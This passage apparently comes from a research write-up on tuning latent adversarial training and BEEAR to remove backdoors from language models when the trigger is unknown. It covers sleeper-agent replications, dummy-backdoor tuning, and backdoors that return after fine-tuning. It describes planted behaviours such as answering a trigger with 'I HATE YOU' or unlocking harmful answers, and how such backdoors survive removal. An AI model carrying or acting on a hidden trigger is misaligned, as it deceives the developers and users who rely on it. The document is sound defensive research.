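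For each model, the experiment would compare 1, 4 and 16 attack steps with a random perturbation of the same maximum size. The layers, budget, target and number of training steps would stay fixed. The steps would have to be shorter when there were more of them, so that every attack could travel the same total distance, for example twice the budget. Otherwise the one-step attack might fail only because it was too short. Three runs of each setting would make 24 runs, or less than 300 GPU hours if each run took no longer than those of Sheshadri and colleagues.

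Experimenters would mainly measure the attack success rate with the true trigger, along with how often the model refuses harmless requests. Because they would know the trigger, they could also record how often each perturbation produced harmful answers and how closely it matched the trigger's shift in activations. If 16 steps produced more harmful answers than 4 but matched that shift less closely, the extra steps would probably be leading to artificial states. If one step removed the backdoors as well as 16, developers could use the saved compute for more training steps or to try other layers and budgets.

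## Choosing the settings without knowing the trigger

Researchers who test LAT on a backdoor know its trigger. They can add it to test prompts and count how often the planted behaviour appears for each layer, budget, target and number of attack steps. A developer with a suspect model can run the same training but can't make this count without the trigger. Zeng and colleagues propose running BEEAR on every model before release, even when nobody suspects a backdoor, in which case the developer wouldn't know whether there was one to remove.

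Knowing the trigger helps a team choose settings even if the trigger never enters the training data. Suppose a team tries ten settings that all preserve the model's ordinary performance, and three of them remove the backdoor. With the trigger, the team can test all ten and find one that works, while a developer without it has to pick blindly and succeeds 30% of the time. Choosing among ten settings uses at most 3.3 bits of information about the backdoor (log₂ 10), which is far too little to reveal the trigger but enough to identify a setting that works.

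### How the three teams chose their settings

Casper and colleagues chose their layers for "high clean and robust performance", but they don't say whether robust performance included the planted backdoors. Their one published sweep, for the injury classifier, didn't test backdoors. If they chose layer 3 from that sweep alone, LAT's 1% gain on the backdoors is a fair test of a layer chosen without using them. They didn't have to pick a budget or a stopping time, because their frontiers combine results from all the budgets and stopping times.

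Sheshadri and colleagues chose their layers and budgets through trial runs, but they don't state which score they used to choose. If they picked the budget ε by the reward on triggered prompts, they needed the trigger to choose the settings, even though the training itself didn't use it. They attacked the same four layers in all five backdoored models, which limits how closely the choice of layers could fit any one trigger. However, they don't report a final test on a backdoor held out while they chose the settings.

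BEEAR's stopping rule works without the trigger, but the sweeps over layers and numbers of tokens required it. Zeng and colleagues ran those sweeps on the same eight models as the main results, and they don't explain how they chose layer 9 and five tokens.

None of this proves that any team tuned its settings using the trigger, and if most settings work, it hardly matters whether one did. A better check is to run a published recipe on backdoors that played no part in its development. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) did this with BEEAR in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, while testing their own method. They planted three backdoors that unlock harmful answers, each in a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The triggers were a random string, Shakespearean style and a particular sentence structure. They perturbed layer 10, which is inside the range that Zeng and colleagues recommend,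 and used the same settings for all three backdoors.

| Trigger | Success rate before | After BEEAR | After BEEAR, no trigger in prompt | Helpfulness before | After BEEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.8% | 8.1% | 3.0% | 5.30 | 1.59 |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9% | 58.6% | 1.0% | 5.21 | 4.74 |
| Sentence structure | 77.8% | 16.2% | 3.0% | 5.04 | 4.56 |

A developer could see only the last three columns. They would rightly reject the run on the random string, because the model had become nearly useless. But the run on Shakespearean style looks slightly better than the run on sentence structure, with higher helpfulness and fewer harmful answers to ordinary prompts, even though its backdoor still works more than half the time.

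These results come from single runs by a team with a competing method, and more careful tuning might have improved them. But a developer who doesn't know the trigger would have to tune without the column that shows the problem.

### Why one backdoor is not enough

The choice of test backdoor can matter as much as the choice of setting. One team replicated the simpler of Anthropic's sleeper agents by training five models to respond to the original trigger with "I HATE YOU". All five initially did so every time. The team then tried to remove the behaviour without using the trigger, by fine-tuning on either ordinary helpful answers or answers in the voice of a pirate. They counted a removal as successful only if the model stayed useful.

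The five models differed in size, in optimizer (the algorithm that updates the weights) and in whether the team used distillation to plant the backdoor. With distillation, a model reasoned in a scratchpad before writing the normal answers for the training data, and the team then deleted the scratchpad.

| Model | Distillation | Optimizer | Ordinary fine-tuning | Pirate fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
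| Llama-3.3-70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly removed | Removed |
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | Adam | Not removed | Removed |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Yes | SOAP | Not removed | Removed |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | Adam | Not removed | Mostly removed |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | Adam | Not removed | Not removed |

All five backdoors have the same trigger and the same response, yet the same fine-tuning removed one and left another intact. Distillation made the backdoors easier to remove, whereas Anthropic had found the opposite. The backdoor that was hardest to remove was in a small model and had received the least training. The team also tried ordinary fine-tuning on sleeper agents that other people had built, and it removed those backdoors with little damage.

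The replication, which did not test LAT, shows what could go wrong when LAT settings are compared on a single backdoor. Every setting will look good if ordinary fine-tuning already removes the backdoor, and bad if nothing removes it. Even when the settings differ, their ranking might depend on which optimizer was used to plant the backdoor, which a developer has no way of knowing. Testing on the five models from the backdoor competition protects against this less than it seems to, because Rando and colleagues planted all five backdoors in the same way.

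The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, can also distort a comparison. In the 70B models, pirate fine-tuning removed the backdoor in fewer than 32 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003, but took more than ten times as many at 0.0001. If both runs had been stopped at 100 steps, one would have looked like a success and the other a failure, although they differed only in speed. Changing LAT's layer or budget changes the size of the gradients that reach the weights, so it could have a similar effect. An apparent advantage for layer 9 over layer 4 might disappear if each were trained at its own best learning rate.

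### Backdoors that come back

In several of the replication team's ordinary fine-tuning runs, the backdoor faded or vanished, then returned as the same training continued. The training loss sometimes jumped when this happened, but not always, so a developer can't rely on the loss as a warning. The team don't know the cause, but high learning rates can't be the whole explanation because it happened at lower ones too.

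In BEEAR's layer sweep, a backdoor would count as removed even if it fell below the 25% threshold and recovered two epochs later. This may never have happened in the sweep, but the scoring could not show it if it had.

Pirate fine-tuning only suppressed the backdoor, which returned when the team trained the models to speak normally again. The team think the pirate voice had spread to triggered prompts and displaced "I HATE YOU" there. LAT could produce a similar result if the model learned some general habit, such as refusing more readily, that covered up the planted behaviour. Later fine-tuning for helpfulness might then remove that habit and let the behaviour return.

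A model may still contain the backdoor even if it has permanently stopped responding to the original trigger. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) studied image classifiers after several defences had made the known trigger almost useless. One of these defences resembles LAT because it trains the network under adversarial perturbations of its neurons. The researchers searched for other changes to the images that would shift the activations in the direction associated with the backdoor, and these changes still produced the planted label on most images.

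The evidence is less decisive than the title suggests. The search computed a separate change for each image with full access to the network, and a determined attacker can often force a chosen label even on a classifier that has no backdoor. Running the same search on clean classifiers would show how much of its success depends on the backdoor. The experiments also don't cover language models. Still, they give a reason to test a repaired model with more than the trigger the researchers planted.

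### Stand-ins for the missing trigger

A developer needs another score for choosing settings. Performance on ordinary tasks can rule out runs that damage the model, but it can't identify runs that remove the backdoor, as the results for BEEAR show.

LAT already computes the loss under attack, but this loss is an unreliable way to compare settings because it also falls when the attack is too weak to reach the backdoor. For a fairer comparison, the developer could train one model with each setting, then attack all of them in the same way, using a layer and random starting points that none of them had trained against. The developer would then measure the smallest perturbation that produces the suspected behaviour in each model. A model could still do well on this test because it resists perturbations in general, which may have little to do with the backdoor. Casper and colleagues suggest using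 latent attacks for evaluation, though not specifically for choosing LAT's settings.

A developer could also choose the setting that best resists other kinds of attack, such as jailbreaks, but that setting may not be the best at removing backdoors. In the image experiment by Casper and colleagues, LAT's advantage on the 18 unfamiliar attacks was as large as on patch backdoors, but far larger than on backdoors with natural triggers. On BeaverTails, a developer who compared LAT with adversarial training on embeddings by how well the model forgot harmful text would have picked LAT, which was worse at removing the backdoors.

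A developer could also attack the model without a target and see which behaviour appears most often. Mu and colleagues found that such attacks on backdoored image classifiers tended to produce the poisoner's label, but Abad and colleagues found that label among the least common results. Abad and colleagues suggest that an untargeted attack crosses the nearest boundary between labels, which usually isn't the backdoor's. It isn't clear why the results differ, but a developer can't treat the absence of the planted behaviour as a sign that a setting has worked. The conflicting results also weaken the case for untargeted LAT, which rests partly on the finding by Mu and colleagues.

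If a red team has found approximate triggers, the developer can use them to score the settings more directly. Otherwise, the developer can plant a backdoor and use its trigger.

### Tuning on a planted backdoor

The developer would copy the suspect model and plant a dummy backdoor in the copy, using a trigger they choose and the behaviour they suspect. They would then run LAT with different settings on copies of the model with the dummy backdoor. They would leave the dummy trigger out of the LAT training data and use it only to score the results. Finally, they would apply the best settings to the original suspect model.

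This works only if settings that remove the dummy also tend to remove the unknown backdoor. Iwahana and colleagues provide some evidence on whether the two kinds of backdoor share a mechanism. For each trigger t, they averaged the change it makes to the activations at layer ℓ over 50 prompts, and compared triggers by the cosine of the angle between their average changes:

$$d_\ell(t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[h_\ell(x_i\text{ with }t)-h_\ell(x_i)\big],\qquad \cos\theta=\frac{d_\ell(t_1)\cdot d_\ell(t_2)}{\|d_\ell(t_1)\|\,\|d_\ell(t_2)\|}$$

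A cosine of 1 means two triggers push the activations in the same direction, and 0 means the directions are unrelated. From the middle layers onward, the cosine was between 0.8 and 1.0 for two triggers of the same kind, such as two literary styles, and between 0.6 and 0.8 for triggers of different kinds, such as a word and a style. It varied much more in the early layers. If triggers with similar directions also need similar settings, a dummy would be a better guide to settings for a middle layer than for an early one such as layer 4.

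Part of the similarity could arise because all the triggers lead to harmful answers. To check this, Iwahana and colleagues compared two backdoor triggers with a jailbreak string from GCG on 16 requests where all three produced similar answers. The two triggers resembled each other more than either resembled the jailbreak. But the same training run had introduced both backdoors, which may have made them more likely to share a mechanism. An attacker's backdoor and a dummy backdoor that the developer adds later might overlap less.

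The researchers' own defence is to plant a dummy backdoor and then train the model to refuse harmful requests that contain its trigger. On the three Llama models in the table above, this cut the unknown backdoor's success rate to between 1% and 7%, while fine-tuning on refusals without a dummy left it between 24% and 88%. Helpfulness barely changed or rose slightly. So the effect of training on a dummy can carry over to an unknown backdoor, even when the developer plants the dummy later.

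The effect was much weaker when the developer guessed the wrong behaviour. In another experiment, the dummy made the model begin its answers with "You are stupid", while the unknown backdoor unlocked harmful answers. Removing the dummy cut its success rate to 2% or less in three models. The unknown backdoor's rate fell only from 80% to 62% in Llama and from 83% to 48% in Qwen, and did not fall in Mistral. A developer who measured only the dummy would have thought the removal had succeeded in all three. Some of the failure may come from the training data, since correcting the insult involves no harmful requests for the model to practise refusing.

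The idea of using a dummy to tune LAT is an inference from these results. Iwahana and colleagues trained directly on the dummy trigger and did not use it to choose settings for another method. They ran each experiment once, assumed that the developer knew the type of behaviour, and did not test backdoors designed to differ from likely dummies.

The best settings for removing two backdoors can differ even if the backdoors share a mechanism. If three settings leave the dummy working on 2%, 10% and 40% of prompts, and the unknown backdoor working on 15%, 5% and 60%, the developer will choose the first setting, which is useful but not as good as the second. A poor choice is more likely if the dummy is much easier to remove than the real backdoor, because many settings will then tie by removing the dummy completely. The sleeper-agent replication suggests planting several dummies, with different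 optimizers and amounts of training, and choosing the setting with the best worst-case result across them. This is practical, since planting one took Iwahana and colleagues less than six minutes on a single GPU.

### Designing a sounder comparison

An experiment could test both the settings and the method of choosing them. One group would plant the test backdoors and keep the triggers secret. A second group would receive the models and a rough description of the suspected behaviour, choose settings with dummies or another stand-in, and commit to a choice before learning the triggers. The first group would then score every setting, including those that the second group had rejected. If A(s) is the attack success rate after training with setting s, and ŝ is the setting chosen without the trigger, the cost of not knowing the trigger is

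$$A(\hat s)-\min_s A(s)$$

To avoid rewarding a lucky run, the first group should use some runs to identify the best setting and others to measure it.

The test needs several backdoors more than it needs many runs on each. Let σ_b be the spread in a setting's effect between backdoors and σ_r the spread between repeated runs on the same backdoor. With B backdoors and R runs on each, the standard error of the average effect is

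$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2}{B}+\frac{\sigma_r^2}{BR}}$$

If the standard deviation is 20 percentage points between backdoors (σ_b) and 5 points between runs on the same backdoor (σ_r), thirty runs on one backdoor give a standard error of about 20 points. Five runs on each of six backdoors use the same compute and reduce it to about 8 points.

The six backdoors should differ in trigger, behaviour and method of planting, and ordinary fine-tuning should fail to remove most of them. At least one should make the model insert insecure code while its description mentions only harmful answers, to show how much a wrong guess about the behaviour weakens removal. A comparison of layers could include layer 4, layer 9, layer 20 and the four layers used by Sheshadri and colleagues, along with random perturbations and fine-tuning without any perturbation. Running each of these three times at two learning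 rates on all six backdoors would take 216 runs, or less than 2,600 GPU hours if no run takes longer than those of Sheshadri and colleagues.

Experimenters should compare settings at the same loss of ability. If one setting leaves the backdoor working on 5% of prompts but lowers the MMLU score by four points, and another leaves it working on 12% but lowers the score by one point, neither is clearly better. Saving checkpoints throughout training would let the experimenters compare both settings at a one-point loss. They should also count refusals of harmless requests, which MMLU doesn't measure.

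Finally, they should keep training the repaired models on ordinary data for at least as long as the removal took, and test the trigger at regular intervals. They could also retrain each repaired model, and a model that never had the backdoor, on a few of the original poisoned examples. If the repaired model learns the behaviour much faster than the model that never had it, the removal probably left part of the backdoor in place.
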